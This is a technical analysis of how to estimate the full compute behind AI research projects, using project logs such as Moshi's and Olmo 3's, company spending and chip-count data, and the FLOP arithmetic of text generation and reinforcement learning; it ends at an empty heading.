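Moshi is a speech model with 7 billion parameters that can listen and talk at the same time. Kyutai, a privately funded research lab, built it in nine months and gave López-Rauhut and colleagues its logs. These cover 3,534 training runs for the most original parts of the system. For the text model that Moshi started from, Kyutai gave only the total and the final run. The whole project took 3.26 million GPU-hours, divided like this:

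| Purpose | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Designing models and tuning their settings, including directions later dropped | 71% |
| Debugging and failed runs | Almost 14% |
| Published ablations and safety analyses | 11% |
| Final training | Under 4% |

Moshi's total-to-final ratio is above 25. But someone estimating compute from the Moshi paper would count the final training, the ablations and the safety analyses, which together make up about 15% of the compute, so the total-to-reported ratio is about 7. It would be lower if the paper also described some of the design and tuning runs in enough detail to count them.

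The number of failed runs is a poor predictor of how much compute they used. Kyutai discarded 1,472 runs, or 42% of those in the logs, but stopped most of them early, so they used only 10% of the compute. Eighty ablation runs used about as much in total, so the average ablation used nearly 20 times as much compute as the average failed run. Excluding the text model, 13% of the runs used 89% of the compute, and 19 runs, each longer than three GPU-years, used 30%.

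"Attention Is All You Need" mentions "countless model variants", but that phrase can't be converted into an amount of compute, because a hundred short trials might use less than one abandoned full-length run. An estimator who can write to the researchers should ask about their longest unpublished runs, which the researchers are also more likely to remember.

Testing the models at intervals during training took another 10% of Moshi's compute, spread over all the categories in the table. A formula based on training tokens would not count it. Evaluation usually takes a much smaller share of a project's compute, but Kyutai had its models generate a lot of speech for people to listen to and other models to score.

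### Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI developed the Olmo 3 language models in two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, each with an ordinary version and a reasoning version. Morrison, Smith and Strubell counted 8.34 million GPU-hours for the project, of which 6.85 million (82.2%) went on development and the rest on final runs. The total-to-final ratio varies greatly between the stages of training:

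| Stage | Total GPU-hours | Development share | Total-to-final ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on general text | 4.07 million | 68.5% | 3.2 |
| Mid-training on selected data, and tests of data mixtures | 2.48 million | 97.5% | 40 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 0.30 million | 92.9% | 14 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 0.07 million | 97.1% | 35 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.41 million | 91.8% | 12 |
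| **All stages** | **8.34 million** | **82.2%** | **5.6** |

The later stages have high ratios partly because their final runs are short, so a team can try many versions. The final mid-training runs took 62,000 GPU-hours, compared with 1.28 million for pretraining. The count excludes the chips that generated synthetic training data.

Morrison, Smith and Strubell don't separate published development runs from unpublished ones, so the total-to-reported ratio is unknown. It is at most 5.6, and it is lower if the Olmo team publicly described any of the development experiments.

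The ratio is also in GPU-hours, not FLOP. Research runs usually have lower utilisation than final runs, so each GPU-hour of development contains fewer operations, and the gap between development and final training would be smaller in FLOP. Morrison, Smith and Strubell mistakenly write that it would be even larger. If the development runs had half the utilisation of the final runs, the ratio would fall from 5.6 to 3.3.

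The difference was probably not that large for Olmo 3. Development took 82.2% of the GPU-hours and 80.9% of the chips' energy, so a chip drew only about 8% less power during development. Power is only a rough indicator of utilisation, though, because a chip can draw a lot of power while doing little useful arithmetic.

### Older records

The first detailed record of this kind is also the most extreme. Strubell and colleagues examined the logs of their own project, LISA, a program that analyses the grammar and meaning of sentences. Over 172 days they had run 4,789 jobs, organised as 123 small searches for good settings. The jobs took 239,942 GPU-hours and training one model took 120, so the total-to-final ratio was about 2,000.

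That ratio was possible only because the model was small. At 2,000 times the compute of its final runs, Olmo 3 would have taken 3 billion GPU-hours to develop, enough to occupy about 340,000 chips for a year. The ratio is also a poor guide to the total-to-reported ratio. Strubell and colleagues estimated that tuning LISA for a new data set takes 24 jobs and 2,880 GPU-hours. If a paper reported one such round of tuning in full, the total would be 83 times the reported compute.

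The final run of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, took 1,082,990 GPU-hours over 118 days, according to *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023). López-Rauhut and colleagues cite this run as 31% of the project's compute, which implies a total of about 3.5 million GPU-hours, or 3.2 times the final run. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, gives the final run's share of carbon emissions as 37%. Both shares cover only work on the cluster where the final run took place, so the true ratio of total to final-run compute was higher. The 2022 paper also cites an estimated ratio of about 2 for OPT, a model from Meta.

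Meta's *LLaMA* (2023) gives a rougher figure for developing its family of models, 2,048 A100 chips for about five months, or 7.5 million GPU-hours if the chips were never idle. López-Rauhut and colleagues and Morrison, Smith and Strubell both describe Meta's reports on these models as covering only final training, but this figure covers development.

### A share that changed as it was cited

The Allen Institute's earlier OLMo models are the most frequently cited case, and later papers disagree about the numbers. Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, measured 813 development runs. Development used 459 megawatt-hours of electricity, compared with 913 for the final runs. They put development at about 50% "of that of training", meaning half as much as the final runs, or a third of the total.

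López-Rauhut and colleagues cite the result correctly, attributing two thirds of the impact to final training. But *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) says development runs can be "at least half of the total footprint". Even Morrison, Smith and Strubell, two of whom worked on the original study, give the development share in that study as about 50% of total compute.

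Development took 680,000 of the 1.65 million GPU-hours, or 41%. The total-to-final ratio is therefore 1.7 by GPU-hours and 1.5 by energy, whereas the misquoted share would make it 2. The development share of GPU-hours doubled from 41% for OLMo to 82% for Olmo 3, a steeper rise than the one reported in the later paper.

The original figures also depend on what counts as a final run. Morrison, Na and colleagues' list of final runs includes six models that the institute trained for internal experiments and never released, which together used 84 megawatt-hours. Counting these models as development would raise development's share of the energy from 33% to 40%, and the ratio of total energy to final-run energy from 1.5 to 1.7.

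### What moves the ratio

Moshi provides the cleanest comparison for judging the effect of novelty, because one lab developed a standard text model and a new kind of speech model for the same system. Total development compute was 6.5 times the compute of the final training run for the text model, and about 40 times for the main speech model. The size of the final runs doesn't explain this difference, because the speech model's final training took less compute than the text model's, but its whole development took more than four times as much.

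López-Rauhut and colleagues attribute the difference to how much researchers already knew about each type of model. For text models, researchers could rely on years of published results and on scaling laws, formulas that predict a large model's performance from tests on small ones. Little of this existed for speech-to-speech models, so Kyutai had to run more of its experiments at full size.

A new method is often one change to an otherwise standard model, as with fill-in-the-middle, so the team can take nearly all the other settings from earlier work. Such a project should be closer to Moshi's text model than to its speech model.

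Experience can lower the total-to-final ratio. Kyutai also built a speech generator to produce training conversations, using a slightly modified version of the main model. In post-training, the stage that teaches the models to handle dialogue, the ratio was about 110 for the main model but only 9 for the generator, because the team had already solved most of the problems while developing the main model.

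Experience from earlier projects has a similar effect, although part of it comes from accounting. Kyutai was a new lab and developed Moshi from scratch, so its logs include exploratory work that an older lab might have done for a previous model. An established team would start with tested code and settings, and the compute used to develop them would count toward the earlier project. If the estimate excludes earlier research, a lower ratio is correct for such a team. No study separates the effect of experience from that of novelty, since Moshi was both a new lab's first model and an unusual one.

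**Number of training stages.** Each stage has its own data and settings to test. Morrison, Smith and Strubell attribute the growth in development between OLMo and Olmo 3 directly to adding stages, which took development from one main cycle to at least six. But added stages explain only part of the growth. Pretraining alone had a ratio of 3.2 in Olmo 3, nearly twice the 1.7 for all of OLMo, so the team evidently also did more experiments for each final pretraining run. The later stages raised Olmo 3's total ratio to 5.6.

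When the final run is short, researchers can do thousands of runs of that size. Flamant, Ghai and Shimizu (2026) connected pairs of small language models so that each could read the other's internal activity. Their paper, *The Bicameral Model*, lists about 26,000 GPU-hours of experiments by type. A typical run for their arithmetic tests took 17 hours on one GPU, so the total equals about 1,500 such runs.

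But most of those hours went to experiments the paper describes. A single search over 889 ways of connecting the models took 15,130 GPU-hours, or 58% of the total, and the appendix reports its results at length. The total-to-reported ratio must therefore be far below 1,500 and may be close to 1. The risk here is undercounting the reported work. The ten training runs that repeated the main arithmetic experiment with different random seeds took only 170 GPU-hours, so counting only those runs would give an estimate about 150 times too low.

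This list is unusually careful, but Flamant and colleagues note that it leaves out several experiments, including the text-based systems they trained for comparison and the models they retrained without a calculator.

The total-to-final ratio is unreliable for small experiments. In these examples it ranges from 1.7 for OLMo to 2,000 for LISA, and much of that range comes from differences in the size of the final run and the number of experiments around it. Counting the reported experiments first removes much of this variation.

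### The NeurIPS checklist

Many machine-learning papers include a checklist from NeurIPS, a leading conference in the field. Its main question about computing resources is whether the paper gives enough information to reproduce the experiments. The request to disclose any compute used beyond those experiments is in the guidelines below the question.

For a methods paper, this is the most direct source of a total-to-reported ratio. *IADR* gives figures, as do *Bayesian Test-Time Inference of Task-Aligned Similarity from Weak Interactive Feedback* (2026), on adapting a measure of similarity to a user's feedback; *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026), on learning with an expert to consult; and *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (2025), on explaining the predictions of networks that process graphs. The table also includes the earlier example, *Multiple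 latent orderings*.

| Paper | Reported experiments | Whole project | Total-to-reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bayesian Test-Time Inference* | 200 GPU-hours | About 300 GPU-hours | 1.5 |
| *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* | 730 GPU-hours | About 1,100–1,460 GPU-hours | 1.5–2 |
| *Sound Logical Explanations* | 34 days on two CPUs | 62 days | 1.8 |
| *Multiple latent orderings* | 251 GPU-hours | 1,155 GPU-hours | 4.6 |
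| *IADR* | 284 GPU-hours | More than 2,900 GPU-hours | More than 10 |

Many answers are less useful. The main question concerns only reproduction, so researchers can answer "yes" and leave out the rest of the project:

- *An Open-Source Training Dataset for Foundation Models for Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) gives 1,872 GPU-hours for training and 50,595 CPU-hours for producing data, but its answer doesn't mention unreported runs.
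- *Causal Edit Serialization* (2026) acknowledges preliminary experiments but leaves them out of its totals.
- *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?* (2026) answers "no" and gives neither the type of chip nor exact running times, though its experiments took only minutes to hours each.

The figures may also be rough. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) gives about 150 GPU-hours for its original runs, an estimate carried over from the paper's first version because nobody had recorded how long each run took. Estimates for unreported experiments are probably even less certain. The "more than ten times" in *IADR* seems to be from memory, and the other round numbers may be too.

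The ratios in the table may be too low on average, because researchers who ran far more than they published may be less likely to give a number. They may prefer a phrase such as the "substantially more" in *Scratchpad Patching*, or may not know the total. People also tend to forget short failed runs, although judging by Moshi's logs, these wouldn't add much.

### What open logs add

*Selected Experiment Reports* from Marin, a project that develops language models in public, links to discussions and run records for dozens of experiments, including many that didn't help. The team tried adding reformatted text from Wikipedia, arXiv and Stack Exchange near the end of training and recorded "No major improvement compared to control" for all three. It also judged a method for transferring settings between model sizes "not worth it" compared with its own rule of thumb. Few of these results would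 appear in an ordinary paper.

Marin's account of its 32-billion-parameter model also shows how the figure for a final run can omit compute used on failed fixes. After 80,000 steps, sudden jumps in the model's error became too severe for training to continue. The team tried rebuilding the state of the optimiser (the software that adjusts the parameters) and then switching to a different one. Neither solved the problem, so the team returned to the 80,000-step checkpoint and changed the model's attention layers.

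A larger loss came in the last stage of training, when the team found that questions from a mathematics test had got into the training data and that its method of shuffling the data was faulty. It went back 32,000 steps and repeated the stage after correcting both problems.

Marin's published total of 6.437 trillion tokens covers only the finished model. It leaves out 1.074 trillion tokens from the abandoned last stage and roughly 0.02 trillion from the failed restarts. The short formula gives 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the finished model and another 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or 17% more, for the discarded training. An estimate based on the published token total would miss this extra compute, even though the team documented all of it.

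The experiment list is also limited because people select its entries by hand, it includes only experiments with at least one run or report, and it gives no compute total. Anyone who wants a total would have to open the linked records and add up the runs. That would be worth doing for one project, since it could produce a ratio as well founded as Moshi's, but the result would describe a team that had decided from the start to work in public.

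### Ideas that never became papers

All the ratios so far come from projects that produced something worth publishing. Their totals include versions that the team tried and rejected, and Moshi's 71% for design and tuning includes whole directions that Kyutai later dropped. But if a team gives up on an idea entirely, there is usually no paper, no checklist and no final run to compare the experiments with.

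The total for one innovation should exclude this compute if the scope covers only the runs made for its paper. But a policymaker who wants to know how much compute a lab needs per successful innovation should include it, because the lab couldn't know in advance which idea would work. Catalogues such as Barnett's contain only successes, so even perfect estimates for every entry would understate the compute per success.

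The size of the omission depends on how many ideas fail and how soon the team stops:

compute per success = compute of the successful project + number of failed ideas × average compute of each

Suppose nine ideas fail for every one that works. If the team drops each failure after using 5% as much compute as the success, the failures add 45% to the successful project's compute. If each failure uses 30%, they add 270%, so the total per success is 3.7 times the compute of the successful project alone. These numbers are only illustrations, since labs don't publish their failure rates or how much compute each failure uses.

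Failed experiments can still use a lot of compute in total, even when they are stopped early. In So and colleagues' search for the Evolved Transformer, designs that failed the first test took about 80% of all training steps. The researchers could report those failures because software had proposed and logged every design. When people propose the ideas, most of the record is in their memories and private run logs.

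A separate multiplier for abandoned ideas is better than a higher total-to-reported ratio, because it keeps the estimate for one paper comparable with the records above and lets readers change the guess if they disagree with it. The multiplier is 1 for a single innovation under the usual scope.

### A range for a typical methods paper

Moshi and the five projects in the checklist table now give us six usable ratios of total to reported compute. The ratio can't be less than 1, so it is easier to work with unreported compute per unit of reported compute. The values are 0.5, 0.75, 0.8, 3.6, 5.7 and 9.2, if we take the middle of the range for *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* and treat "more than ten times" as just over 10.

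The geometric mean of these values is about 2 units of unreported compute per reported unit, which gives a central ratio of total to reported compute of 3. If the values follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with the same spread, 90% of projects would have between 0.27 and 15 units of unreported compute per reported unit. Adding the reported unit gives ratios from 1.3 to 16.

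Six projects are too few to support that calculation on their own, and allowing more strictly for the small sample would widen the range at both ends. The likely biases partly offset each other. Researchers with the most unreported work may be the least likely to give a figure, which would make the ratios too low. But the ratios measure chip time, and rough trial runs probably do less arithmetic per hour than the published experiments, so the ratios in FLOP should be somewhat lower. Olmo 3 offers some support for the middle of the range, because its ratio can't exceed 5.6 despite six stages of development.

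**For a typical methods paper, a defensible choice is therefore a total-to-reported ratio of 3, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 15.** The estimator should adjust it when there is information about the project:

| Situation | Suggested central ratio | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers state their full compute | Their own figure | Direct evidence, even if approximate |
| The paper reports its large searches and failed variants in detail | 1.5 | Little is left to add |
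| An established team makes one change to a standard model | 2–3 | Most settings come from earlier work |
| A new team builds an unfamiliar kind of system | 7 | Moshi is the closest record |

The suggested values in the last three rows are judgements, and the interval around each should still span several-fold. The ratio applies to the paper's whole list of experiments. If an estimate covers only the final run of a large language model, the total-to-final ratio is the right one instead. From the records, that ratio appears to be about 3 to 7 for a standard model and 25 to 40 for something as new as Moshi.

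## Working backwards from company spending and chip counts

A company's compute bill covers everything it ran, including the failed runs and abandoned ideas that papers leave out. An estimator who knows what a company spent, or how many chips it used, can calculate its total operations without guessing the ratio of total to reported compute. The difficult part is deciding how much of that total belongs to one innovation, because the company was working on many things at once.

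### From dollars to FLOP

Dividing spending by the rental price gives GPU-hours, and the hardware method converts those into operations:

FLOP = (spending ÷ price per GPU-hour) × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

MiniMax, for example, reported $141 million of research and development (R&D) compute in its stock-market filing. Denain and Wu assume that it rented H800 chips. At $2 per GPU-hour and 25% utilisation:

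$141 million ÷ $2 = 70.5 million GPU-hours

70.5 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.25 ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That would keep about 8,000 chips running all year. The extremes of Denain and Wu's ranges, $3.00 with 15% utilisation and $1.50 with 35%, give 2.5 × 10²⁵ and 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly a fivefold difference.

The price also has to match the date of the spending. GPU-hour prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so a dollar bought nearly a quarter fewer operations in May than in January.

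### Starting from chips or electricity

OpenAI has disclosed that the data centres it uses had an electrical capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100-equivalents, which count each chip by its peak throughput relative to an H100. The conversion implies roughly 1,900 watts per H100-equivalent in 2023 but only 1,100 in 2025, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. Using the 2023 value for 2025 would understate the chip count by a factor of 1.8.

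OpenAI's spending provides a check on estimates of its chip count. If the company's capacity grew at a steady rate during 2025, it averaged about 900,000 H100-equivalents, or 7.9 billion H100-hours over the year. Epoch AI cites press reports that put the company's cloud bill at $16 billion. That works out to $2.03 per H100-hour, which is well within the usual range of prices.

This method counts the chips a developer uses, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes from the chips it owns. OpenAI rents nearly all of the chips it uses. Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, but its research lab DeepMind probably used only 1.6 million, with a 90% interval from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

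These totals include the compute for serving customers. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between customers and R&D, so at 25% utilisation its R&D used about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

### How much of the money went on final runs

For three companies, Epoch AI's researchers have compared R&D compute spending with the estimated cost of training the models that the companies released.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Spending period | Release dates of the models counted | Share spent on final runs |
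|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 2024 | About April 2024 to March 2025 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | October 2024 to September 2025 | 2025 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | July 2024 to June 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 | 12.3% |

**OpenAI.** The $5 billion comes from press reports on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so it includes projections for the last quarter. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but OpenAI was spreading the research cost over "multiple years" of accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the research figure to $2 billion. Assuming three years would raise the total to $6 billion and lower the share of final runs to 8%, so this guess matters little.

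GPT-4.5 alone matters much more. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. The geometric midpoints give 185 million GPU-hours and a cost of about $390 million, four fifths of the $480 million that the 9.6% represents. All three lowest values give $130 million and all three highest give $1.2 billion, although the inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme.

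The method also values final runs at an assumed market price, but everything else at the price OpenAI actually paid. Chip counts suggest OpenAI paid more than the assumed price. If its chip stock grew steadily from 103,000 to 386,000 H100-equivalents, it would have had 1.9 billion H100-hours in 2024. Its total compute bill, including $1.8 billion for serving customers, was $6.8 billion, or $3.60 per H100-hour. At that price, final runs would take about 16% of R&D spending instead of 9.6%. The 16% figure is probably too high, because older chips cost more per operation and would have raised the average above the price of the H100s that trained GPT-4.5.

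**Z.ai.** Companies pay for training before they release a model, so Denain and Wu matched each spending period with the models released one quarter later. A separate Epoch AI breakdown of company spending lists $183 million of R&D compute for Z.ai in the first half of 2025, which leaves only $33 million of the $216 million total for the half-year before. Because spending grew so quickly, moving the spending period by even three months would change the total considerably. The $216 million covers only fees to outside providers. Z.ai also has some servers of its own, so its true total was higher and the share spent on final training runs was lower.

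The same breakdown lists $142 million for MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025, slightly more than Denain and Wu's figure for the twelve months to September. Either one of the periods is wrong or the two figures count different things. If $142 million covers only nine months, MiniMax spent more over the full year, and final runs made up less than 22.6% of that spending.

MiniMax's result also depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video generator whose training compute is unknown. Denain and Wu estimate its cost at $18 million, with a 90% interval from $5 million to $51 million, and argue this is reasonable because the Hailuo products brought in a third of MiniMax's revenue. Leaving out the whole Hailuo family reduces the share of final runs from 22.6% to 12.2%, close to the shares for Z.ai and OpenAI.

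But that removes Hailuo's final runs while keeping its experiments in the total. If Hailuo used a third of R&D compute, matching its share of revenue, final runs would make up 18% of R&D compute for the remaining products. The evidence that MiniMax devotes a larger share of its compute to final runs than the other companies do is therefore weak, but Hailuo alone does not explain the apparent difference.

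Denain and Wu ran the calculation for the two Chinese companies 50,000 times, randomly drawing values for price, utilisation and any unknown FLOP counts. In each run, they used the same price and utilisation for all models because market conditions affect them all. Drawing separate values for each model would have let the errors cancel and made the results look too precise.

The paper's main text gives a utilisation range of 5–20% for reinforcement learning, a stage in which the model generates answers and learns from their scores, but the appendix gives 1–10%. The appendix describes the simulation, so its range is more likely to be the one used for the results. At the midpoints, each reinforcement learning operation costs 3.2 times as much under the appendix's range. If reinforcement learning made up 5% of the FLOP in final runs, a figure chosen only for illustration, using the appendix's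 range instead of the main text's would raise the cost of those runs by 23%.

### Why a share of dollars is not a share of FLOP

Spending, like Olmo 3's GPU-hours, includes time when chips sit idle, so a dollar usually buys fewer operations in experiments than in final runs, as Denain and Wu point out. The table shows the effect of assuming that the rest of R&D has half the utilisation of final runs. None of the companies has published the real ratio.

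| Company | Final runs' share of dollars | Final runs' share of FLOP | Total-to-final ratio in dollars | Total-to-final ratio in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9.6% | 18% | 10.4 | 5.7 |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | 37% | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | 22% | 8.1 | 4.6 |

Final runs still account for a minority of the FLOP in every case. They would reach half of OpenAI's total only if the rest of its R&D ran at about a tenth of the final runs' utilisation, which is hard to believe. For MiniMax, the rest of R&D would have to run at 29% of the final runs' utilisation, which is possible if many chips sat idle between experiments.

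These ratios are not directly comparable with those from project logs such as Moshi's, because a company's total includes abandoned ideas and unreleased models, and its final runs cover several products.

### Anthropic's 2026 filing

Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, up from $2.334 billion in the same period of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of this went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). If everything not spent on serving customers was R&D, Anthropic spent at least $6 billion on R&D compute in six months. Epoch AI's estimate for all of 2025, based on press reports, was $4.1 billion.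 Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is preliminary and may change, but it is better evidence than a leaked projection.

Converting the money into FLOP is harder than for MiniMax, because Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and chips from Nvidia and AMD (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). No single rental price fits all four, but the chip count gives an estimate of the average price. Epoch AI puts Anthropic at 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 0.84 to 1.72 million. Without any growth, that many chips would supply 5.2 billion H100-hours in half a year, which works out at $1.73 each. Capacity did grow, so the real price was probably lower, and using $2 or more would give too few operations. At $1.73 and 25% utilisation, $6 billion buys about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

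Finding the share of compute used for final runs would also require knowing the training compute of Anthropic's released models and choosing the dates carefully. Forlini puts compute spending at $5.6 billion for the second quarter, which leaves $3.3 billion for the first. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the third quarter at nearly $10 billion. Moving a six-month window forward by one quarter would therefore raise total spending by more than 70%.

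The filing lists $542–567 billion that Anthropic has committed to future compute and infrastructure. This amount does not belong in the formula because it covers contracts of up to 20 years, many of which had not started.

### How Whitfill and Wu measured research compute

A company-level estimate can determine whether we conclude that a shortage of compute would hold back automated research. Whitfill and Wu estimated two elasticities of substitution, 2.58 for raw operations and −0.10 for experiments near the size of the largest models, and these support opposite conclusions.

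Above 1, runaway acceleration on a fixed stock of chips is possible if the returns to research are high enough. Below 1, their model allows it only if progress in algorithms makes further progress easier, which they consider fairly implausible.

Both estimates assume that research compute is always one third of training compute. This ratio seems to come from the same reported figures that Epoch AI used for OpenAI, $1 billion for research and $3 billion for "training". But Whitfill and Wu multiply the ratio by the FLOP of published models, which mostly reflect final runs, whereas most of OpenAI's $3 billion was not spent on final runs. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent 9.4 times as much on other R&D computing as on final runs, which is 28 times the ratio that Whitfill and Wu assume.

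An error of 28 would do no harm if it were the same every year, but the fixed ratio causes another problem for the −0.10. That estimate comes from an equation of this form:

ln(R/H) = a + σ ln(w/r) + b ln(T)

R is research compute, H the number of employees, w the wage, r the price of compute, T training compute and σ the elasticity. If R is always T/3, then ln(R) is just ln(T) minus a constant, and it can move to the right-hand side:

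−ln(H) = a′ + σ ln(w/r) + (b − 1) ln(T)

Research compute has dropped out, and σ is unchanged. The −0.10 therefore reflects how headcount varied with prices and training compute, not how much research compute the companies used. Real data on research compute could change the estimate substantially. For it to exceed 1, the ratio of research to training compute must have slightly more than doubled each time wages doubled relative to compute prices, with training compute held constant.

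The 2.58 estimate is also sensitive to the choice of method and data. It fell to 0.89 (standard error 0.10) when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, and to 1.49 (standard error 0.67) when they used only data from 2020 onwards. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the dividing line of 1, and neither estimate is clearly different from it.

In other models of automated research, "compute" means something different. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses it to mean the inference compute that runs the automated researchers, and leaves a full accounting of experiments and training to later work. Anyone who puts an estimate of R&D compute into such a model has to check which kind of compute the model uses.

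### From a company total to one innovation

Dividing the total among projects is the weakest step in this method, because companies don't publish a list of their projects or the compute each one used. MiniMax spent about $109 million on R&D compute other than final runs, or 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the rates in the first example. An equal split gives each project 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP if there were 10 projects and 4.9 × 10²³ FLOP if there were 100, so the estimate for each project depends on a guess about how many there were.

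An equal split is also unlikely to be right, given how unevenly Moshi's compute was spread among its runs. Splitting compute in proportion to the number of researchers on each project is little better. Someone writing faster code for a chip may need a few minutes of testing, while a colleague comparing mixtures of training data needs weeks.

The undivided total is still useful as an upper bound, since no project can have used more compute than the whole company. The estimator should assume a low price, high utilisation and the full period over which the project ran, because these make the total higher. The total should also include compute from any chips the company owned or a partner supplied free. For MiniMax, a price of $1.50 and utilisation of 35% give 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Neither value is a hard limit, so a more cautious bound might use $1 and 50%, which gives 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

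The bound is often too loose to help. Barnett's figure for the original paper on multi-token prediction, 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP, is about 300 times smaller than even the lower of these bounds. The bound becomes informative when the reported experiments are large relative to the company's total compute. Suppose a company of MiniMax's size published a method whose reported experiments took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Total-to-reported ratios from 1.3 to 15 would put the total between 2.6 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the bound of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cut the top of that range by more than half. Subtracting the final runs of unrelated products would lower the bound further.

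## Counting text generation and AI research agents

An estimate built up from training runs usually leaves out the compute used to generate text, although a company's compute bill includes it. This omission mattered little when most of a project was pretraining, in which a model learns from existing text. In reinforcement learning, a model has to write long answers before it can learn from their scores. Developers also have models write training data, and AI agents (language models that use tools to work through a task in many steps) now propose ideas, write code and run experiments. The 6 × N × D formula covers none of this work, because it counts only the tokens that a model is trained on.

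### The arithmetic of generated text

A model that generates text runs only the forward pass, so each token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, plus attention over the text so far:

FLOP per token ≈ 2 × N + 4 × L × d × C

N is the number of active parameters, L the number of layers and d the attention width, as in the training formula. C is the number of tokens already in the context. *LEAP-LLM* (2026) counts generation this way for models that interpret heart recordings, and *Efficiency-Effectiveness Reranking FLOPs for LLM-based Rerankers* (2025) does so for models that sort search results.

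In a model with 32 billion parameters, 64 layers and a width of 5,120, generating each new token takes about 1.3 million FLOP of attention for every earlier token. This raises the total by 10% over a 10,000-token answer to a short prompt, and by about a third over a 32,000-token answer. Once the context reaches 49,000 tokens, attention takes as much arithmetic per new token as everything else.

The formula assumes a key-value cache, which stores the results that attention needs from earlier tokens. Without one, the model would have to process the whole text again for every new token. Writing 10,000 tokens after a 1,000-token prompt would mean processing 60 million tokens instead of 11,000.

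Utilisation is low because a model generates text one token at a time. For each new token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, but it does only two operations with each parameter. An H100 can do about 300 16-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte, and a 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes, so the chip would need to generate about 300 answers at once to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. Each answer also has its own cache, so batching doesn't reduce the cache reads needed for each answer. *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) concludes that practical batches are far too small to reach peak throughput.

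Reading a prompt is more efficient than writing a response because the model can process all the prompt's tokens together. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) puts utilisation during writing at a third to a fifth of the level during reading, for short contexts. If reading reaches the 30–50% utilisation typical of large training runs, writing reaches 6–17%.

### Reinforcement learning in Olmo 3

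In reinforcement learning, some chips generate answers, called rollouts, and others train the model on them. Generation takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token and training takes 6, so generation is a quarter of the arithmetic if the model trains on every rollout exactly once. Some methods also run a reward model, which scores the answers, or a value model, which predicts the score at each token. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts these models' operations separately.

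Generation takes a much larger share of the chips' time. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3, Morrison, Smith and Strubell attribute 87% of the energy used in the model's own post-training to generating rollouts. The rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and the training chips sat idle about 75% of the time waiting for them. This post-training used 17 times as much energy as post-training the ordinary 32-billion-parameter version.

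The 87% figure depends on an estimate that each generating chip drew 600 watts. The energy figures for all four Olmo 3 models imply exactly that value, so it was probably assumed rather than measured. Generation's share of GPU-hours, which doesn't depend on power, is 71%. If the chips drew 400 watts, generation would still account for most of the energy, at 82%.

The published token counts and GPU-hours also give a rough estimate of utilisation. In the table, the generating chips are assumed to have generated as many tokens as the training chips processed, and the operations used for attention are left out.

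| Stage of the 32-billion reasoning model | Tokens | GPU-hours | FLOP | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 trillion | 1,050,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 31% |
| Reinforcement learning: training | 18.7 billion | 27,400 | 3.6 × 10²¹ | 3.7% |
| Reinforcement learning: generation | 18.7 billion (assumed) | 68,500 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 0.5% |

The true figure for generation is higher, because the team discarded some rollouts before training and attention adds perhaps 10%. But the figure would reach 5% only if the chips had generated about ten times as many tokens.

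Utilisation was about 1.4% across the two parts of reinforcement learning combined. This is within the 1–10% range in Denain and Wu's appendix but below the 5–20% range in their main text. Applying pretraining's 31% utilisation to these GPU-hours would overstate the operations 22-fold.

Reinforcement learning therefore took 9% as many GPU-hours as pretraining but only 0.4% as many operations. It adds little to Olmo 3's total FLOP, but it adds substantially to the cost and to the time the work would take on limited hardware.

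### Synthetic data

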